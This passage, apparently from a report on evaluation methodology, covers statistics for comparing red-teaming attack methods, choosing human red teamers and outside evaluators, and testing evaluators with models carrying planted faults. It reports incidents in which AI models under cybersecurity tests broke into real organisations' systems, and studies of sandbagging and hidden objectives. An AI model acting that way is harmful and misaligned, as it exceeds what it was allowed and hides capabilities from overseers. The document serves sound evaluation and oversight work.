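2. Draw 60 of the 60 test items in the same way, using the same draw for every prompt layout so that the comparison stays paired.
3. Recalculate every success rate and every difference between layouts.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

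With GPT-5.4 judging mathematics answers, attacks succeeded 28% of the time under the plain layout and 60% with the fake tool result. The interval for the difference ran from 13 to 50 points. Treating the 18 × 60 = 1,080 results for each layout as independent would have given an interval from about 28 to 36 points, less than a quarter as wide. Success rates varied widely between searches, with standard deviations of 36 points under the plain layout and 39 with the fake tool result, so running only one search per layout would have given the difference a standard error of 53 points.

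The bootstrap keeps the three attacker models fixed, so its intervals don't show what a fourth attacker might find. The intervals are also much wider for the stronger attacks. When Gros and Gleave compared the 75th percentile of the searches instead of the average, the same difference was 54 points, with an interval from 7 to 84. A team that cares most about a method's best attacks needs more searches than one that cares about its average.

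A standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of test items per search:

items per search = √((cost of a search / cost of a test) × (variance within searches / variance between searches))

In the plain layout above, a search used 140 judge calls and a test uses one. The variance was about 0.13 between searches and 0.07 within them, so the formula gives about 9 items per search. Testing each attack on 9 items instead of 60 would have freed enough judge calls for six more searches and cut the standard error of the average by about a tenth. Each search should get different items, or the luck in one small set will affect all the searches. The calculation leaves out the attacker models' computation, which would raise the number of items per search somewhat.

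### Eight methods and 800 runs

Suppose the team has eight methods and can afford 800 runs. It could give each method 100. Or it could run a two-stage trial:

1. Run all eight methods on the same 40 items, for 320 runs.
2. Keep the three with the highest scores.
3. Run these three on 160 new items, for 480 runs.
4. Choose between them on the new results.

The table compares the two designs, using the bell-curve approximation and independent runs except where it says otherwise.

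| | 100 runs each | 40 each, then 160 for three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the best, if it has a rate of 40% and the other seven have 30% | 75% | 77% |
| Chance of picking the best, if the rates are 40%, 35% and six at 20% | 77% | 81% |
| Standard error of a final score of 40% | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Average overstatement of the winner, if all eight have a rate of 30% | 6.5 points | 3.1 points |
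| Power to tell 40% from 30% among those in the final comparison | 32% | 47% |
| The same, with shared items as in the paired example | 63% | 83% |

The two-stage trial is only slightly better at finding the best method. When seven methods are equally good, 40 runs are too few to sort them, and the first stage eliminates the best one about 19% of the time. The design works better when several methods are clearly weak. Its larger advantage is that the team learns more about the methods it might use.

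The reported score should come only from the second-stage runs. If all eight methods have a true rate of 30%, the three that survive the first stage will average about 37% in that stage, because they were selected partly by luck. Adding each finalist's 40 first-stage runs to its 160 new ones would raise its score by about 1.3 points on average. The second stage also needs new items, because reusing the old ones would carry over any luck in which items were drawn.

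The winner's new score is still somewhat too high, because it is the highest of three. The team can shrink it towards the finalists' average or test the winner alone on a final batch of held-back items.

Sequential halving takes the same idea further. It splits the budget equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the methods after each one. With eight methods and 800 runs, each method would get about 33 runs in the first round, the best four about 67 each in the second, and the last two about 133 each in the third. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make evaluation more efficient, describes related methods that concentrate tests on likely winners, and notes that with a fixed budget they redistribute testing rather than reduce it.

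### Looking at the results early

Teams naturally check results as they come in and are tempted to stop when one method looks clearly better. An ordinary significance test assumes a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. If two methods are equally good, every extra look gives luck another chance to produce a significant difference:

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Threshold at each look that keeps the total at 5% |
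|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

The last column comes from Pocock's group sequential design, a method from clinical trials that uses the same stricter threshold at every planned look. With five looks, a trial that never stops early needs about 23% more runs than a single-look trial with the same power.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's design to 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50 on a public leaderboard for models that interpret images. When two models were more than 2 points apart, the design usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full evaluation and often remained unresolved even then.

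They also used a rule that stops testing when the difference is clearly smaller than a margin the user considers unimportant. With a margin of 2 points, this saved many tests on nearly equal pairs. A red team could adopt both rules, but these results come from a leaderboard with about 14,400 items, and the first look came after 600. Pocock's thresholds rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation with 20 runs. Arviv and colleagues also didn't correct for comparing many pairs, which a team with eight methods would have to do.

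Some teams can't plan when to check their results because a provider may withdraw a model or the money may run out. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) says that paid evaluations routinely stop early for such reasons, and outlines a test that remains valid whenever the team stops. Such a test works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary $1 and, each time the two methods disagree on an item, bets half its money on method A at even odds. If the methods are equally good, the expected profit is zero, and the chance of the money ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore significant at the 5% level, however often the team checks.

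In the earlier example, A won 15 disagreements and B won 5. Each win for A multiplies the money by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so the team would have 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about $13.70. The team would have to continue testing, although a one-sided test at a fixed sample size would have given p = 0.02. The team must choose each stake without using the result it is betting on, and if items come in clusters, it should bet once per cluster.

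A trial that stops when one method pulls ahead tends to stop when that method has been lucky, so the measured lead is on average too large. Sequential tests do not correct this bias, so a team that needs an accurate estimate of the winner's rate should run the winner on new items after the trial stops.

### Making the choice

At the end of the trial, the team should compare the interval for the difference with the smallest difference that matters, say 5 points. If the interval for A's lead runs from 7 to 19 points, A is the better choice. If it runs from −3 to 4, the methods are equivalent for the team's purposes. If it runs from −4 to 14, the trial is inconclusive, and the team should treat the methods as tied for now.

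The plan should include a rule, set before the trial, for breaking ties. Cost is often decisive. For $1,000, a method that costs $5 per run and succeeds 40% of the time finds 80 failures, while one that costs $2 per run and succeeds 36% of the time finds 180. These counts can mislead if the cheaper method keeps finding the same fault, so the log should include which fault each success exposed.

Another way to resolve a tie is to keep several methods, which is worthwhile if they find different faults. Results on shared items show whether they do. In the paired example, A succeeded on 40 items and B succeeded on 5 that A missed. Suppose a third method, C, succeeds on only 20 items, but A missed 15 of them. A and C together cover 55 items, while A and B cover only 45, even though B scores higher than C on its own.

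A fair test of any second method compares it with another run of the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a correlation of 0.62 between repeated runs of one attack. At that correlation, a second run of A would succeed on about 9 new items. B adds fewer than that, so the team would do better to run A twice, but C adds more and is worth including.

To build a larger set, the team can start with the best method and repeatedly add the one that covers the most items not yet covered, stopping when rerunning a method already in the set would add as many. This procedure always covers at least 63% as many items as the best set of the same size. Eight methods give 56 possible sets of three, so the chosen set's coverage is also subject to the winner's curse, and the team should measure it on items that weren't used to choose the set.

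### What a wrong choice would cost

More runs are worth buying only if they might change the choice and if the change would matter. If the leader is ahead by d, and the team had no reason beforehand to expect a difference of any particular size, the average loss from choosing the leader now is

expected loss = SE × [φ(d/SE) − (d/SE) × (1 − Φ(d/SE))]

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Suppose the top two finalists score 38% and 34% on 160 separate runs each. The difference is 4 points, with a standard error of 5.4 points. The second method has a 23% chance of being the better one, but the expected loss from choosing the first is only 0.7 points, because if the second is better, it is probably not much better.

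Further testing could gain at most that 0.7 points on average, even if it revealed the true rates exactly. If the team will make 1,000 attempts with its chosen method, that amounts to about 7 more failures found. A gain that small would rarely justify another 320 trial runs, unless the trial uses the real target and the runs themselves find useful failures.

The same arithmetic can justify a long trial when the candidates are safety fixes. On a system that receives a million dangerous requests a month, a failure rate 0.7 percentage points higher means 7,000 more harmful answers each month.

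### When there is no time for a trial

The International Network says it is still an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, but it recommends small runs before large ones. Even ten items per method on the current target are useful. A method with a true success rate of 30% would fail on all ten only about 3% of the time, so a method that fails on all ten is probably a poor choice. Five items would be a weaker check, because the same method would fail on all five 17% of the time.

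Ten items are too few to rank the remaining methods. If the team already uses one with a long record, it should stay with it unless a rival has a large lead on comparable past results. Otherwise, it should divide the real work among two or three methods of different kinds. If the team has no idea which method is best, dividing the work gives the same expected number of successes as picking one at random, with less risk of giving all the work to the worst one.

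The team should assign items to the methods at random and log every attempt. If testers choose which method to try on which item, they may save the hardest items for their favourite, and the scores will not be comparable. With random assignment, the work becomes a small trial, and the team will have a better record for choosing methods before the next release.

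## Choosing red teamers and evaluation organisations

A safety team can run an automated method on a hundred new items overnight and rerun it if the result looks odd. It can't do that with people, because they charge by the day, get tired and remember what they saw last time. Their track records are usually shorter than those of automated methods, and would be harder to interpret even if they were longer.

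### Few engagements, all different

An evaluator rarely gets the same target, access and deadline twice. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. An evaluator that found nothing in four days might have found a serious fault in 20, so its record depends partly on how much time its clients allowed.

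Staff also change. If the testers who found an organisation's best-known fault have since left, its record reflects the work of people the buyer would not be hiring. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people who do red teaming in China or work closely with those who do. More than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody had more than four years.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows how many faults an evaluator missed. An evaluator that reports five faults in a real model may have found five of six or five of fifty. Many results also stay unpublished, so a buyer may see only the engagements that went well.

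Individual red teamers have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people spent about 45 minutes each trying to draw harmful answers from a language model. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The group's success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes. Each person made about four attempts. If all 20 had a true success rate of 63%, about three of them would succeed on all four attempts by luck, and a team hiring on this record would probably pick those three.

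### Who is on the team and what they are told

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue for mixed teams in which technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulation, and subject specialists assess what the system could do in the real world. They add that most company red teamers know little about law, ethics, history or other cultures. The argument is reasonable, but it isn't a measurement, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how many more faults a mixed team would find. They also point out that the field has no agreed criteria for assessing red teaming.

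The evidence about instructions is better. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some did not define what would count as harmful.

The experiment used instructions that Anthropic, Meta, AISI, Gray Swan and the Korean university KAIST had used with human red teamers. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the kind of harm, and the most detailed named one specific harm, such as instructions for making the poison ricin. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five open models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812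 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Name only the kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Name a narrower category | 16.1% |
| Name one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |

The averages for level of detail hide opposite patterns for different types of harm. The success rate for physical harm and harm to autonomy fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. Psychological harm was the only type for which the rate rose again at the highest level of detail. The effect was largest on particular models. On GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, compared with 5.3% when they named a specific harm. Two equally skilled contractors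 could get success rates that far apart because their clients wrote different briefs.

The results for examples and definitions are weaker than 20,812 attacks would suggest. Rewriting never changed whether a text had examples, so the comparison is between only the five original texts. The published averages imply that two of them had examples. Even if both beat all three others, that would happen by luck one time in ten. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the texts could explain these results. They found the same patterns with a stronger model as the attacker, but this doesn't rule out those differences. The evidence on level of detail is sounder because they deliberately varied it within every text.

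The experiment involved no human participants and held the attacker's expertise fixed, so it can't show whether people respond to instructions in the same way or whether mixed teams do better. But it gives buyers a reason to hand every candidate the same written brief and keep that brief with the results, because the brief may partly explain why a red team finds little of one kind of harm.

### Four teams and one planted objective

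In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams search a model for a planted fault without knowing what it is. Three of the four teams found the planted objective. The Wilson interval for the share of such teams that would succeed is 30% to 95%. Since all four teams examined the same model, even this wide interval applies only to that one objective.

The teams also had different access to the model. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the only team to fail was the one with the least access, so the game can't show how much access helps. It is also a poor guide to which team to hire, because each winning team has succeeded in its only attempt, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 100%.

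Adding more models to an auditing game doesn't help much if only one team plays. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models for deliberate underperformance, and the researchers concluded that they could not estimate a detection rate. They also couldn't repeat the game, because the team had learned the answers.

### Incidents without a denominator

Bad results are as hard to interpret as good ones. Irregular is a company that builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. In its capture-the-flag tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information. During 2026, several models reached real systems instead. The companies gave these accounts:

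- Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration involving Irregular had left a route open, reports Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic called this closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment, and said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.
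- OpenAI said that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had let its models reach the public internet. One of them compromised a website that had the same name as the fictional target, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.
- Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, as Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.
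- Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.
- Irregular said that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. It had earlier said that no model escaped from a sandbox, meaning an isolated test system. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it attributed most of the problems to internet access controls, and argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access.

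To compare Irregular with another contractor, a buyer needs a failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of tests. The number of tests Irregular has run is not public. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients. Its later account of the incidents did not include a total, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

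Anthropic's figures come closest to a rate. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real system, or about 1 in 23,500. That is the rate for Anthropic's evaluations, but Irregular's rate depends on how many of those runs used the contractor's environments. It would be 0.004% if all of them had and 0.4% if only 1% had.

The numerator is uncertain too. Anthropic's share of the problem could be counted as six runs or three incidents, or as part of a single issue under Irregular's description. Since one faulty set-up can spoil many runs, the most useful rate would probably be faulty environments divided by environments built.

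A count of failures can mislead without the number of evaluations that could have failed. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). The same outside partner had built all four. If that partner had an average error rate and built 90% of the evaluations that could have gone wrong in this way, it would account for all four failures about 66% of the time. If it built 10%, the chance would be 1 in 10,000. Both figures assume the failures were independent, which they may not have been.

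Whether an incident becomes public also depends on whether anyone looks for it. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything. Another contractor may have no known incidents because its set-ups are better or because no client has searched the transcripts. A buyer should ask every contractor how many environments it has built, how many have been checked for leaks, and what the checks found.

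### What the new rules ask for

Demand for evaluators is growing faster than their track records. NPR reports that in the White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The promise is voluntary, and the quoted wording requires independence but no evidence that the evaluator's past findings were right.

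California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A state could keep a public register of auditors, but being listed would be evidence of accuracy only if auditors had to pass a test first. The EU's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Qualifications are some evidence of skill, but results are more direct evidence.

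The most detailed conditions come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. It published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 is a standard and checklist covering matters such as who controls the evaluator, what conflicts of interest it has and how much time it gets. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about evaluators who work inside a company. It calls for five things:

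- independence from the company
- several evaluation organisations with different expertise
- openness about methods and findings
- protection from retaliation
- access equal to that of senior employees who do similar work

The letter calls for "deep relevant technical expertise" but proposes no way to measure it. An evaluator could meet all five conditions and still miss most faults.

The Forum's conditions are meant to make evaluators' findings credible. If a company can withdraw funding, threaten a lawsuit or edit the report, readers can't tell whether a favourable finding reflects the model or pressure from the company. The Forum presents the conditions as a minimum that others should standardise and enforce, and says embedded evaluators should complement other outside scrutiny, not replace it.

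Critics doubt that the Forum's members are independent enough to set the terms. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of them share funders, board members and former staff with one another and with the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists gaps in AEF-1, which covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or a direct competitor, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman found this in the assessment's published disclosures, so the tie was public.

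He also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of AI products give it a similar reason to stay on good terms with the companies, NPR reports. Accenture, which is evaluating Anthropic's models from inside, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products to other firms. If that business is significant, the arrangement would break the Forum's first condition.

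Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the AI companies. METR says its policy is to weigh the skills it needs against possible bias.

Bak-Coleman's examples show ties that could bias an evaluator. Neither these examples nor the Forum's conditions show whether any finding is correct. Checking that would require evaluations for which someone knows the answer.

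### Proficiency tests with planted faults

In a proficiency test, an outside body prepares samples whose contents it knows and checks whether a laboratory reports them correctly. A similar test could work for AI evaluators, using models with planted faults like those in AuditBench. The organiser would give each evaluator the access and time it would have in a real engagement.

Suppose a good evaluator finds 80% of planted faults and a weak one finds 50%. How well a test separates them depends on its length:

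| Models with a planted fault | Pass mark | Good evaluator passes | Weak evaluator passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 74% | 19% |
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 20 | 14 | 91% | 6% |
| 40 | 27 | 98% | 2% |

Five models are too few, especially when many evaluators take the test. If 20 weak evaluators took a five-model test, about four would pass, compared with about one on a 20-model test. This assumes the 20 models have 20 different faults, since planting the same fault in several models provides less evidence about an evaluator's skill.

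The set also needs models without a planted fault, to expose evaluators that report every suspicion as a finding.

A test like this measures what an evaluator can find when it knows someone is checking. It doesn't show what the same evaluator would report about a client that may hire it again, which is the critics' main worry. To test that, the organiser would have to plant a fault in what looks like an ordinary engagement. The fault would be hard to disguise from evaluators with employee-like access, but the method might work with those who only send prompts to a model.

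### Two evaluators on one system

A buyer can also use a real model to learn how accurate evaluators are, by having two of them examine it separately. The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

If evaluator A finds n_A faults, evaluator B finds n_B and m faults appear on both lists, then

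estimated total = n_A × n_B / m

Suppose evaluator A finds 12 faults and evaluator B finds 10, with 6 in common. A found 6 of B's 10, so its detection rate is about 60%. If 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20. Together the evaluators found 16 different faults, which leaves about 4 that neither found. With counts this small, the estimated total has a standard error of about 3.

The formula assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that A finding a fault doesn't change the chance that B finds it. Neither assumption is likely to be true. If a model has 10 easy faults that each evaluator finds 90% of the time and 10 hard ones that each finds 10% of the time, each will find about 10 faults, with about 8 in common. The formula would then estimate about 12 faults, when there are 20. It is safer to treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

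Evaluators with different specialities cause the opposite error, because their findings overlap less and make the total look too large. The Forum's letter calls for several organisations across a range of risk areas. That would cover more risks, but a biology specialist and a cybersecurity specialist can't check each other's work. The letter also calls for evaluators to publish how their conclusions differ, which would be most informative when two of them have tested for the same thing.

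The developer's own staff could be one of the two evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a company's in-house evaluations. The overlap in their findings is informative only if the outsiders finish their work before they see the in-house results, and both teams test the same version of the model and use the same definition of a fault.

### Publishing every engagement and checking later

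Suppose an evaluator has completed 12 engagements and publishes only the 4 in which it found a serious fault. Its public record is 4 out of 4 (Wilson interval 51% to 100%), while its full record is 4 out of 12 (14% to 61%). Evaluators could prevent such selective reporting by announcing each engagement when it starts and later publishing the result, even if they found nothing. Each entry should give the model version, the number of working days, the access given, the brief and the names of the staff. Confidentiality agreements would often restrict what evaluators can publish, and the Forum asks companies in its letter to limit these agreements.

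Even a complete list shows only how often an evaluator reports faults, which also depends on how many faults its clients' models have. Comparing its reports with the faults that users and researchers find after release would show some of what it missed. Anthropic had a check of this kind when its recruits found no universal jailbreak and a public test then produced one, although a group of recruits that size could easily have missed it by luck.

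Later checks also miss faults that stay hidden, and users will find a larger share of the faults in heavily used models. If the evaluator caught a fault and the developer fixed it, that fault won't appear in use, so the evaluator gets no credit for it unless the developer confirms the fix.

Developers rarely respond publicly and specifically to evaluators' serious findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Some companies may have fixed the fault quietly, and others may have judged the finding mistaken. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't use those findings to score the evaluator. A short public reply to each serious finding, saying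 whether the company could reproduce it, would take little effort and make evaluators' records more informative.

### Cost, and evaluators who learn the test

A good test is slow and expensive. If an evaluator needs two working days per model, testing 20 models with planted faults would take 40 days, ten times as long as SecureBio had with Astra. Including models without faults would take longer still. Hiring a second evaluator roughly doubles the cost of an engagement.

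Planted faults and duplicate engagements can both be spread across many jobs. A client could plant one fault in a copy of its model for each engagement, so that an evaluator builds up 20 results over 20 jobs, though its staff may change in that time. Duplicating a random tenth of engagements would add only about 10% to the total cost. If evaluators didn't know which engagements were duplicated, they would have a reason to be careful in all of them.

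Evaluations also need funders who gain no influence over the results. A 2025 article in Tech Policy Press called charitable funding for outside assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and proposed that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund. The fund could also pay for proficiency tests and second evaluators. It would make each evaluator less dependent on a single client, but evaluators would still depend on the industry for money.

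Evaluators, like developers of automated methods, will also learn what the test contains. AuditBench has 14 planted behaviours, and an evaluator that knows them can prepare for those alone. Staff who move to another organisation take their knowledge of old test models with them. Planting a fault may also leave traces that natural faults don't, and an evaluator that learns to spot these traces could pass without getting better at finding natural faults.

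The organiser can slow this down by retiring models after use, reporting only total scores and including new kinds of fault in every round. It can then compare each evaluator's results on familiar and new kinds of fault. If an evaluator found 9 of 10 familiar faults but only 4 of 10 new ones, and the two sets were equally hard, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The 4 out of 10 would be a better guide to how the evaluator would do on the buyer's next model.
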